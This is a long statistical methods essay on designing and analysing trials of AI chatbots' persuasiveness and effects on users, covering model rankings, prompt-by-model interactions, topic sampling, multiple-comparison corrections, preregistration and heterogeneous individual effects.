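Chen, Kalla and Le describe a stable ranking with Claude at the top, GPT and Gemini in the middle and Grok at the bottom. The data support Grok's place better than Claude's. Grok came last all four times, and the chance of that would be 1 in 256 if the models were equally persuasive. GPT-5 beat Claude once in the table, and on the five-point agreement scale Claude came first in only two of the four rows. Averaged over all four, Claude's effect on that scale was 0.58 of a step, against 0.56 for GPT-5.

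Small groups can also hide differences between models. In the book-shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of their five models after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the 2,012 participants were split across five shopping conditions and five models, leaving only about 80 people in each combination. Even without the correction, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 22 percentage points or more, which is larger than any gap between models in the table above.

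### Patterns across many models

Researchers can often learn more by asking what makes models persuasive than which of two models is better. Hackenburg and colleagues studied the first question in their 2025 trials. The table shows how many people a simple trial would need to detect each of the main differences they found, if ratings have an SD of 27 and the analysis doesn't adjust for earlier answers.

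| Difference | Scale points (95% interval) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average conversation against no persuasion | About 9 | 140 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.50 | 930 |
| Information prompt against basic prompt | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 2,200 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 4,500 |
| Personal details about the user against none | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 62,000 |

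Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the model, the prompt and the use of personal details within the same trials, rather than running a separate trial for each row. In this *factorial design*, a single conversation counted towards several comparisons. A comparison of two prompts could use conversations with every model, instead of only the few hundred or thousand with one model.

The figure for computing comes from a line fitted through the effects of 17 models, the largest of which used tens of thousands of times as much computing as the smallest. The slope of such a line can be estimated precisely even when neighboring models are too close to tell apart. The line can also be wrong about particular models. GPT-4.5 probably used about five times as much computing as GPT-4o, so the line predicts it would be about 1.2 points more persuasive, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was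 1.25 points more persuasive than GPT-4.5.

Nobody randomly assigned computing power to models, and companies that train larger models may also train them differently afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave a set of open models identical further training. Among these, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models with their developers' own further training, the gain was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). The 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size also suggests that further training can matter more than scale.

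### A prompt that helps one model and hurts another

The information prompt, which tells the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, was the most persuasive of the eight prompts in the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same prompt in half of their conversations and a plain instruction to persuade in the other half, and found no overall advantage for the information prompt. In August, it did slightly better on the minimum wage (13.9 against 13.3 percentage points) and slightly worse on tuition (19.6 against 21.0).

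These averages hide large differences between the models.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| **November 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
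| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

*Effects compared with the placebo group, in percentage points, pooled over issues and directions.*

Most of these changes could be due to chance, but the drop for the GPT models probably isn't. It appeared on both issues in August and in all four combinations in November. When GPT-5 argued against a higher minimum wage, for example, the information prompt cut its effect from 18.1 to 9.9 points, with a standard error of 1.5 on each figure.

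Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the prompt depends on the model. A general claim such as "information prompts make AI more persuasive" therefore describes an average over whichever models the researchers included. In November, the simple average of the four changes was −1.4 points, but it would have been +1.3 without GPT-5.

The ranking of models depends on the prompt as well. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 came first. With the information prompt, it came last. Someone assessing the danger from a model should probably look at its most effective prompt, because a propagandist can try several and keep the best. On that measure GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are level, at 20.4 and 20.3 points. (Picking the higher of two noisy estimates flatters every model a little, so a careful assessor would test the chosen prompt again on new people.)

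The prompt's effect also varies between models from the same company. In preregistered tests, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the information prompt helped two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, more than it helped the older GPT-4o. In trials by Chen, Kalla and Le, the prompt hurt OpenAI's next models the most of the models tested.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement on a rating scale, while the headline results of Chen, Kalla and Le are shares of people. When Chen, Kalla and Le's results are measured on their five-point scale, the information prompt did slightly better than the plain prompt on both issues in both experiments. Its average lead was about 0.04 points, or 7% of the plain prompt's effect, and was just short of statistical significance by a rough calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues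 found a 27% advantage. The results of the two sets of trials therefore differ on how much the prompt helps on average, and less clearly on whether it helps.

Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that the results may conflict because the trials tested different models, or because of how Lin and colleagues, who also found that facts matter, tested this. They forbade the AI to use facts, which may have made it worse at arguing in general. The second explanation can't account for the disagreement with Hackenburg and colleagues, who added an instruction to use facts, as Chen, Kalla and Le did. The trials also differed in country and number of issues (707 against two), and any of these differences could matter.

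Evidence is mixed on whether models persuade people by giving them facts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the 2026 trials against expert humans, and found that the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' effects. Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, and found that citing sources and numbers had essentially no association with how much people were persuaded. Urging people to act, for example by calling their representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt.

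Neither analysis shows what caused the persuasion. An AI may suggest calling a representative because the user has already been persuaded, and groups that make more claims also differ in other ways. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning both strategies to several models. It would have to be large because, with two models and two prompts, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an overall prompt effect of the same size.

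Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently their best model, but that ranking may partly depend on the strategy they used. In the attitude experiments, they gave all their AI persuaders the information strategy, which favored Claude over GPT in the trials by Chen, Kalla and Le.

### More people cannot replace more topics

In the November experiment, the standard error of Claude's effect was 1.4 percentage points on the minimum wage alone. It rose to 5.1 points when Chen, Kalla and Le added the tuition data, even though this roughly doubled the number of people.

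It rose because the wider estimate covers a second source of uncertainty. Claude's effect ranged from 7.1 points, when it argued against in-state tuition, to 31.4, when it argued for it. Chen, Kalla and Le treated the four combinations as a sample of the positions a chatbot might argue. With only four, varying this much, nobody can say precisely what the average would be over many others. (They had preregistered a method that assumes one common effect for each model, and they report that their results hold with either method.)

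Suppose a trial spreads $N$ people per group evenly over $k$ topics, and $\tau$ is the spread of the true effect between topics. The standard error of the average effect is then given by

$$SE^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{2\,SD^2}{N}$$

Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term, so the standard error can't fall below $\tau/\sqrt{k}$ however large $N$ is. For Claude, the estimate of $\tau^2$ was 0.010, so $\tau$ is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With four combinations, the minimum standard error is √(0.010/4), or 5 points, which is nearly all of the published standard error.

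| Topics | People per group, in total | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 2.1 |

*A yes/no outcome near 50%, no adjustment for earlier answers, $\tau$ = 10 points.*

Recruiting a hundred times as many people barely reduces the standard error, whereas using ten times as many topics halves it without adding participants. These numbers are rough, because four results give only a crude estimate of $\tau$. The four results also come from only two issues, and people with different initial views heard different arguments, so some of the variation may be between people rather than topics.

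Political scientists have developed designs for this problem. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, point out that researchers often test a general theory on one topic, although the result may depend on the topic. Clifford and Rainey, in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, describe a single experiment as one of many designs that researchers could run in parallel. *The limits and strengths of single topic experiments* summarizes the approach, in which researchers draw a random sample of topics, run the same experiment on each, and combine the results with a model that estimates both the typical effect and how much it varies.

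Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this in 2025. They started with 10 issues from opinion polls and assembled 697 more from topics on the website of the polling firm YouGov and policy positions that GPT-4o wrote. They removed unclear or unsuitable ones by hand. The topics aren't a random sample of British politics, because there is no list to draw one from. But with 697 topics, even a $\tau$ of 10 points would add only about 0.4 points to the uncertainty.

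A trial doesn't always need many topics. An election regulator worried about one referendum needs a trial with many people on that one question. In the trials against expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues treated the debaters' 10 issues as fixed, so the narrow intervals apply only to those issues. The AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 scale points across the issues but was statistically significant on all 10, which is some reason to expect a lead on other issues.

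This problem affects rankings of models less than estimates of a single model's effect. A position that is easy to argue is easy for every model, so much of the variation between topics cancels out when researchers compare models on the same topics. The published November averages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 are 18.7 and 11.8 points, with standard errors of 5.1 and 3.0, which makes them look indistinguishable. But Claude's lead in the four rows of the earlier table was 12.3, 2.2, 6.8 and 6.0 points, which gives a mean of 6.8 with a standard error of only 2.1. With only four rows, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 13.4 points, but it excludes zero.

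"The information prompt" is only one of many ways to word its strategy. Language models can respond differently to small changes in wording, so a trial with one prompt per strategy can't separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the wording. Advertisements have the same problem. The campaign video on tuition was a single film, and a better or worse one would have changed the AI's lead. Conversations cause less trouble because the AI writes a new one for each participant, so differences between conversations are already included in the variation between people. If researchers instead showed the same AI-written message to 5,000 people, their sample of messages would still be one.

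### When the model changes or disappears

Drug trials can last for years because the drug stays the same, but the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that a company can update an AI model mid-trial without telling anyone. While planning a cybersecurity experiment, one expert noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

If a model update reaches every participant at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still valid, but it measures the average effect of two versions. If the update reaches only some participants, people in the same condition get different treatments. An update to one model can also change the order of a ranking. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the newer version of GPT-4o was about 36% more persuasive than the older one. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Grok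 4 on tuition was only 19%.

Companies also replace their models faster than researchers can publish. A new generation of models came out shortly after Chen, Kalla and Le launched their August experiment, so they ran the second experiment within three months. Researchers can test a new model on a benchmark in an afternoon, but testing it on people, as one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, means recruiting a new group of participants.

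Researchers then have to compare models across trials, which is risky. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet against campaign advertisements on three issues and found them equally persuasive, 0.1 percentage points apart. In a second paper, a later generation of models beat the tuition advertisement by 6.8 points. The instructions had also changed, from a detailed guide based on door-to-door canvassing to the plain and information prompts, and the typical chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation, up from 281. Chen, Kalla and Le favor better models as the explanation, but no model appeared in both papers, so the data can't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

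Researchers can compare models tested in different trials by including a *common reference condition* (the same model with the same prompt) in every trial and measuring each new model's lead over it. Grok 4 can serve as the reference for August and November. When the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage, Claude's effect barely changed, from 15.9 points for Sonnet 4 in August to 16.2 for Sonnet 4.5 in November, while Grok 4's effect fell from 12.7 to 10.2. Claude's lead therefore grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points. By this measure, the newer Claude is 2.8 points more persuasive, with a standard error of about 2.7. On tuition, the same calculation gives 8.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.7.

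The calculation assumes that any other change between the trials affected both models equally. That is doubtful here, because the August trial included people who already agreed with the chatbot and the November trial did not. The calculation also assumes that Grok 4 stayed the same. Paskov and colleagues report proposals that developers guarantee fixed model versions for the length of a study and give researchers secure access to old ones. An open model such as Llama 3.1 is a safer reference, since researchers can keep their own copy.

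A comparison through a reference model also contains the chance errors of four groups instead of two. With groups of equal size, it needs twice as many people in each group to be as precise as a direct comparison. Researchers can add people only to the new trial, so the old trial's errors limit the comparison's precision, however large the new trial is.

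## How do many comparisons and flexible analysis produce false findings?

The 19 models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 form 171 pairs. If all 19 were equally persuasive and researchers tested every pair at the 5% level, about 8.6 pairs would still show a statistically significant difference on average, and the probability of at least one false positive would be about 90%. The false positives would tend to cluster, because a model that happened to get unusually persuadable participants would beat many of the others at once. This would look like consistent evidence that it was the best.

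The number of tests grows quickly when a trial varies several things. Four models make six pairs, but comparing each pair with two prompts, on two issues and with two outcome measures takes 48 tests. If nothing differed, an average of 2.4 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Repeating everything separately for men and women raises the number of tests to 96 and the expected number of false positives to 4.8. Readers who see only the two most striking results can't tell that 94 other tests were run.

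### Ten P values and three corrections

Suppose a trial compares users and non-users of a companion chatbot on ten outcomes. The table lists invented P values for these outcomes from smallest to largest, with the limits that two of the correction methods set.

| Rank | Outcome | P value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours online | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Sleep | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
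| 3 | Loneliness | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Time with friends | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Anxiety | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Trust in AI | 0.033 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Spending | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | Exercise | 0.20 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | Self-esteem | 0.45 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | Interest in politics | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without any correction, seven outcomes are significant.

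The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts as significant only if its P value is below 0.005, and only the result for hours online meets this threshold. The correction keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests, at 5% or less. This holds however the tests are related, because the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the ten separate 0.5% risks.

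*Holm's* method compares the smallest P value with 0.05/10. If it passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05/9, then the next with 0.05/8, and so on. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. Here the first three pass and the fourth, for time with friends, fails, so three outcomes are significant. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results. The main reasons to prefer Bonferroni are that it's simpler and that matching confidence intervals are easy to calculate.

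The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method sets the limit for each P value at its rank times 0.05/10. Researchers start from the largest P value and work down until they find one within its limit, which here is anxiety, at 0.024. Anxiety and every outcome with a smaller P value count as significant, including time with friends, even though it missed its own limit. This gives five significant outcomes.

Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee, however. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The proof assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. The 5% is an average over those results, so anxiety is much more likely to be a false positive than hours online. Researchers can also loosen the limits by adding outcomes that are sure to change, such as time spent talking to the chatbot.

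All three corrections reduce power. A trial with 80% power for a single test has only about 50% power for the same effect at the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests. Restoring 80% power takes 70% more participants, the same increase needed for the 0.005 cut-off that Kelly and colleagues recommend. The required sample size grows slowly after that, and 171 tests require only about two and a half times as many participants as one test.

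Velez and colleagues used Holm's method to correct for testing nine ratings of their chatbot. Four differences between the covert and control groups, including how biased people found the chatbot, had uncorrected P values of roughly 0.005 to 0.007. After correction, all four P values were 0.049, so the differences were only just significant.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some knew the participant's answers to a long survey, and some had no personal information. The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons to the preregistered outcomes and allowed for it when they planned the sample size.

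The study labels some tests as exploratory and does not correct them for multiple comparisons. This is common practice, but it means readers have to make the correction themselves. Excluding a check that people noticed the personalization, the study reports P values for 27 exploratory comparisons between a personalized chatbot and the ordinary one. Eight are below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. A Benjamini-Hochberg correction would leave three of the eight significant. In two of these three, people were less inclined to take a personalized chatbot's advice after the first session.

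Correcting for multiple tests deals only with chance, so a result that survives correction may still not have the cause it seems to have. In the first session, the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its extra instructions on how to personalize may explain the difference.

### Pulling estimates towards the average

A *multilevel model* changes the estimates instead of the cut-off. It treats the true effects of the models in a trial as varying around a common average, and pulls each estimate towards that average. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. If the true effects have a spread of $\tau$ and one model's estimate has a standard error of $s$, the pooled estimate is

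$$\text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} \times (\text{raw estimate} - \text{average})$$

Suppose the average effect is 9 points, the standard deviation of the true effects across models ($\tau$) is 2 points, and one model has a raw estimate of 14. If that estimate has a standard error of 2 points, half of the model's lead over the average is likely to be luck, and its pooled estimate is 11.5. If the standard error were 1 point, the pooled estimate would be 13. Pooling shrinks extreme results from small groups the most, so fewer pairs of models look different. A rough version of this calculation would cut Claude's 3.6-point lead over Grok in the August 2025 tuition experiment by about half.

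Partial pooling doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. It usually makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for a model that really is exceptional, because it pulls that model's estimate toward the others. This is a drawback if the trial is meant to find one unusually dangerous model. The method also needs a reasonable estimate of $\tau$, which is hard to get from only four models.

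### Should researchers correct at all?

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial in which GPT-4 gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. The analysis corrected for multiple tests, and Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the results would have been statistically significant without the correction.

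The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test and so underreported the potential risk. In his view, the Bonferroni correction suits running many unrelated tests without a clear prior hypothesis. This trial had one obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. A simple test on all the accuracy scores combined would have given a significant result.

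Marcus is right that combining the scores can reveal an effect that separate tests miss. Suppose AI raises scores on each of five tasks by 1.5 standard errors. Each P value is 0.13, so none is significant even without correction. If the five scores are independent, their average is 3.4 standard errors from zero, and its P value is 0.0008. But people who do well on one task tend to do well on others, and with a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the P value of the average would be about 0.05. The combined test is more convincing if researchers commit to it in advance, because critics who choose a test after seeing the results also have some flexibility.

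Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends partly on the claim. *You've Changed* (2025) tests whether a company has altered a model that outsiders can use but not inspect. It compares many features of the model's text over time and concludes that the model has changed if any one of them differs significantly. A single false positive can make that conclusion wrong, so a Bonferroni correction makes sense. By contrast, if a trial has one primary outcome and the other tests only add detail, there is little reason to make the primary test stricter.

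Whether to correct for multiple comparisons also depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a trial tests for ten possible harms, with 80% power for each, and the chatbot causes one of them. Without correction, the trial has a 20% chance of missing the real harm and produces 0.45 false alarms on average. With a Bonferroni correction, the chance of missing it rises to 50% and the average number of false alarms falls to 0.045. Leaving out the correction is therefore better if missing a harm is more than about 1.35 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one chatbot in 20 causes any harm, most trials have no real harm to find, and this threshold rises to about 30 times.

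For many harms, missing one would plausibly be more than 30 times worse than a false alarm, especially if a false alarm leads only to a second trial. A sensible policy is therefore to use a lenient cut-off for the first search, then test any findings on new people with a strict one. A developer that wants reassuring results has an incentive to make the first cut-off strict. By adding 15 irrelevant outcomes to a set of five, it can lower the Bonferroni limit from 0.01 to 0.0025.

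### Why the best condition looks better than it is

Researchers who test many versions of an AI often report the most persuasive one. That version's result probably reflects good luck as well as a good design. If 19 versions are equally persuasive and the standard error for each is 1 point, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 1.8 points on average. A multiple-testing correction may show that the top version is better than average, but the estimate of how much better will still be too high.

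The simplest remedy is to choose the winner using half of the participants and measure its effect on the other half. Chance variation in the second half's outcomes had no influence on the choice, so it doesn't inflate the estimate. But each step has only half the data. *Cross-fitting* uses everyone for both purposes by dividing the participants into, say, five parts. Researchers use four parts to predict which conditions will work best in the fifth, then repeat this with each part in turn, so no person's outcome contributes to the prediction for that person.

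Hackenburg and colleagues used cross-fitting to estimate how far an AI designed for maximum persuasion could shift attitudes. They trained a *random forest*, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict attitude change from the study, model, extra persuasion training, prompt and use of personal details. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured the participants' actual attitude change, which was 15.9 scale points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2.

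The correction probably mattered. The last of the three trials used four models, each with and without extra persuasion training, and eight prompts. That makes 64 combinations, with at most about 300 people in each. If all 64 had been equally persuasive, the highest-scoring one would have looked about 2 points better than it was by chance, assuming that earlier ratings predicted later ones well.

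The figure of 15.9 is therefore much more trustworthy than the top result from a long table. It still has a margin of error of roughly 2 points either way, because it comes from 500 people. No single AI held all 500 conversations, so the figure describes a mixture of the most promising combinations. Choosing the top 200 or 2,000 would have given a different number. Hackenburg and colleagues label several other analyses as preregistered, but not this one. The "69% more persuasive" figure is relative to an average that includes small, weak models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o already averaged 11.8 points, so the gain over a strong model is closer to 4 points than 6.5.

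### What a preregistration has to fix

Flexible analysis can produce a false finding even when a researcher runs only one test, if they choose that test after seeing which groups, outcomes and exclusions give a clear result. Preregistration makes such choices visible because readers can compare them with a dated public plan. The plan for a trial of AI users has to cover more than the plan for most survey experiments.

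| What to fix | What the plan should say |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version and its settings, and what happens if the company changes or withdraws it |
| System prompt | The full text, and a date after which nobody edits it |
| Exclusions | Whether people stay in the analysis if they leave early, fail an attention check or get a refusal from the AI |
| Outcome coding | How answers become scores, and where neutral answers go in a yes/no measure |
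| Direction of the test | One-sided or two-sided |
| Stopping rule | The final number of participants, or the planned times for looking at the results |
| Family of tests | The primary outcome, the tests that researchers will correct together, and the method |

A researcher who chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the result raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. A researcher who checks the results after each fifth of the participants, and stops as soon as P is below 0.05, raises it from 5% to 14%.

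Refusals are a problem particular to AI. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, Claude declined to persuade in one conversation and discussed both sides instead. One refusal in thousands of conversations makes no difference. But if a model refused in a tenth of conversations and researchers dropped them, the model would look more persuasive than it is in use, and the remaining participants might no longer be comparable to the control group.

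Researchers often improve prompts by trial and error, so a trial needs a firm date after which the prompt cannot change. Velez and colleagues used an automated method to revise their hidden instruction, testing drafts on opening messages from earlier conversations. They finished before assigning people to groups and did not change the instruction during the eight weeks. If they had kept revising it while watching people's views, they would have been searching for the best of many treatments.

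### Two candid records

Velez and colleagues list six departures from their plan, which they registered after assigning people to groups but before collecting any outcomes.

| Departure from the plan | Could it have altered a conclusion? |
|---|---|
| They added an economics story and suggested topics for all groups partway through | Yes, because more people then heard the hidden arguments |
| They decided later how to turn answers into a yes/no vote | It affects the 1-point and 21-point figures, but probably not the large gap between them |
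| They simplified the way they predicted how often basic income would come up, and ran a required check late | Probably not |
| They compared the weekly surveys with a larger control group | No, since no week was significant with either group |
| They corrected the ratings of the chatbot for multiple tests | No, since the four differences stayed significant |
| They canceled the second final survey | Yes, because it would have shown how long both effects lasted |

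Everyone got the added features, so they can't have biased the comparison between groups, but they did change the treatment. At the earlier pace, about 40% of the covert group would have heard about basic income by the end, instead of 60%. If the effect is proportional to that share, it would have been about 0.023 SD instead of 0.034, and the one-sided P value about 0.10 instead of 0.025. The main result might then have been "no significant effect", but the conclusion that hidden arguments do little would have been the same, or a bit stronger.

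The canceled survey is the most regrettable departure. The small first effect sounds like a good reason to drop it, but it would also have measured what remained of the overt conversation's effect after four weeks, and so how much of the tenfold gap between the two lasts. If researchers generally follow up only large effects, the published evidence on persistence will come from an unrepresentative set of trials. (Canceling the survey also left fewer tests in each family, which makes the remaining corrections slightly milder.)

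Velez and colleagues' plan allowed some of the analyses only if the third of participants with the most predicted openings got at least twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest. The team should have checked this before exporting any outcomes, but did so about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. The ratio was 2.4, so they ran the analyses and found that people with more openings were no more persuaded. The late check is less worrying given this result, because a team searching for a significant effect would probably have kept looking.

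Chen, Kalla and Le planned to average each model's results as if the model had one common effect, but switched to a method that lets the effect vary between issues and directions. Applying the planned method to their published November estimates gives the following comparison.

| Model | Planned method (95% interval) | Published method (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8 (15.7 to 19.9) | 18.7 (8.7 to 28.6) |
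| GPT-5 | 15.0 (13.0 to 17.1) | 15.6 (9.9 to 21.3) |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (12.6 to 16.7) | 14.7 (6.5 to 23.0) |
| Grok 4 | 11.4 (9.3 to 13.6) | 11.8 (5.9 to 17.8) |

*Effects compared with an unrelated video, in percentage points.*

The models are in the same order with both methods and each still has a clear effect, so Chen, Kalla and Le are right that their main results hold with either one. But the published method makes the results look much less certain. The intervals for Claude and Grok overlap by about 9 points, whereas they don't touch with the planned method. A researcher trying to exaggerate the findings would want the opposite change. The published method also suits a claim about political issues in general, while the planned method only supports claims about these four combinations of issue and direction.

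The failed video was a more serious problem. Chen, Kalla and Le moved the people who saw a blank page instead of the minimum-wage advertisement into the placebo group. This probably changed the AI's estimated effect little, since neither a blank page nor an unrelated video contains an argument. But it left the study without a randomized comparison with a human campaign on that issue.

With the figure borrowed from an earlier study, the AI's lead over the advertisement was 3.9 percentage points, or 2.2 standard errors. After reweighting, the lead was 7.7 points, or more than seven standard errors. The standard error of the advertisement's effect also halved, which is unusual because reweighting normally makes estimates less precise. The conclusion that AI beats campaign advertisements is therefore well supported for tuition, where the video worked, but much less so for the minimum wage.

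### What preregistration leaves open

A vague plan can leave researchers almost as much flexibility as no plan. If the plan mentions only "attitudes towards basic income", they can still choose a scale or a yes/no measure, either of two control groups, either of two exclusion rules, and whether to adjust for earlier answers. These choices allow 16 different analyses, all consistent with the plan.

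Preregistration doesn't oblige anyone to publish. A company testing its own product might prefer to withhold significant evidence of harm, whereas the usual worry is that researchers will withhold null results. Suppose the company runs eight trials with 110 people each, and its chatbot harms users by 0.2 SD. Each trial has 18% power, so six or seven will probably find nothing significant. The company could publish only those, each properly preregistered and honestly analyzed. A public registry helps outsiders notice the missing trials, but only if the company registered all eight.

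A preregistered plan can also commit researchers to a poor measure. Akbulut and colleagues preregistered two questionnaires about how much people had revealed to the chatbot, and neither showed a difference between groups. In an exploratory analysis, they counted the disclosures in the messages and found that the number rose faster among people whose chatbot had a memory (P = 0.011). A new trial would need to confirm that result, but the count may be the better measure because people don't necessarily notice how much they reveal.

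### Remedies

In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. This deals with both vague plans and unpublished null results. But the review is slow, and the model to be tested may be withdrawn before it ends. To allow for this, the plan could give a rule for choosing the model, such as the newest version available from a given company on the day recruitment starts.

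A *sequential design* lets researchers look at the results early without raising the false positive rate. They fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter cut-off at each. With five equally spaced looks, one standard method requires P to be below about 0.016 every time. The largest possible sample is about 23% bigger than in an ordinary trial, but the trial can stop early if the effect is large. Another method requires an extremely small P at the first look and a P below about 0.041 at the last, and adds only about 3% to the largest possible sample. Sequential designs work better for survey experiments on AI persuasion, where outcomes arrive within minutes, than for trials in which everyone starts together and finishes eight weeks later. However, trials that stop early for a large effect tend to overestimate it.

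Researchers can also run every reasonable analysis and report them all, which statisticians call a *multiverse analysis*. Readers can then see whether a result depends on one particular choice. Someone who dislikes a finding can still obscure it by adding dozens of poor analyses, so the method works best when the preregistration lists the analyses.

Independent reanalysis is a tougher test because other people choose the methods. Kelly and colleagues cite a large project in the social and behavioral sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. This is a reason to trust the direction of a result in a trial of AI users more than its exact size, particularly when a decision depends on a difference of 1 or 2 points.

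## Can a small average effect hide large effects on some people?

An average effect of 2 points could mean that every participant moved 2 points, or that 5% of them moved 40 points and the rest didn't move at all. If a trial reports only the average, readers can't tell which of these or many other possible patterns occurred.

| Pattern on a 0–100 scale | Average effect | Spread of individual effects (SD) |
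|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up 2 points | 2 | 0 |
| 20% move up 10, the rest don't move | 2 | 4 |
| 5% move up 40, the rest don't move | 2 | 8.7 |
| 55% move up 20, 45% move down 20 | 2 | 19.9 |
| Half move up 10, half move down 10 | 0 | 10 |

Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, describe a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. That figure is an average, since each patient either survives or dies. The same average could come from a drug that saves 250 of 1,000 patients and does nothing for the others, or from one that saves 350 and kills 100.

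AI can easily have opposite effects on different people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's trial of sycophancy, the ordinary chatbot moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. If equal numbers lean each way and move equally far, the average choice doesn't change. The researchers could detect the effect because they had asked each person before the chat which way they were leaning.

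### What the average leaves open

For a yes/no outcome, *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) sorts people into four types: those who would say yes with or without the treatment, those who would say no with or without it, those it changes from no to yes, and those it changes from yes to no. Because researchers see each person in only one condition, they can't count these types directly. The shares of yes answers in the treatment and control groups limit how large or small each type can be, but usually don't determine its exact size.

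In the book-shopping trial, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book from the search page and 61.2% did so after talking to the persuasive AI. Ignoring sampling error, the AI must have steered at least 38.8% of people to a sponsored book. It could have steered as many as 61.2%, if everyone who chose one with the AI would have chosen something else on the search page. In that case, it would also have steered 22.4% of people away from sponsored books.

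We therefore learn little from the trial about any one shopper. Zhang and Richardson prove that if the share of yes answers is between 5% and 95% in both groups, the only valid 95% prediction interval for a person's effect includes help, harm and no difference. Adding participants doesn't narrow the interval. Rare outcomes allow tighter limits on how many people the treatment could have helped. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only 5.2% of the people with AI finished the core tasks, so the AI can have caused success in at most about 5% of that group.

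The range of possibilities is just as wide for ratings. Suppose ratings have an SD of 27 in both groups and the AI group's average is 2 points higher. The SD of individual effects could be zero, if the AI raised everyone's rating by 2 points. It could also be 54 points, if the people who would otherwise have given the lowest ratings gave the highest ones after talking to the AI, and vice versa.

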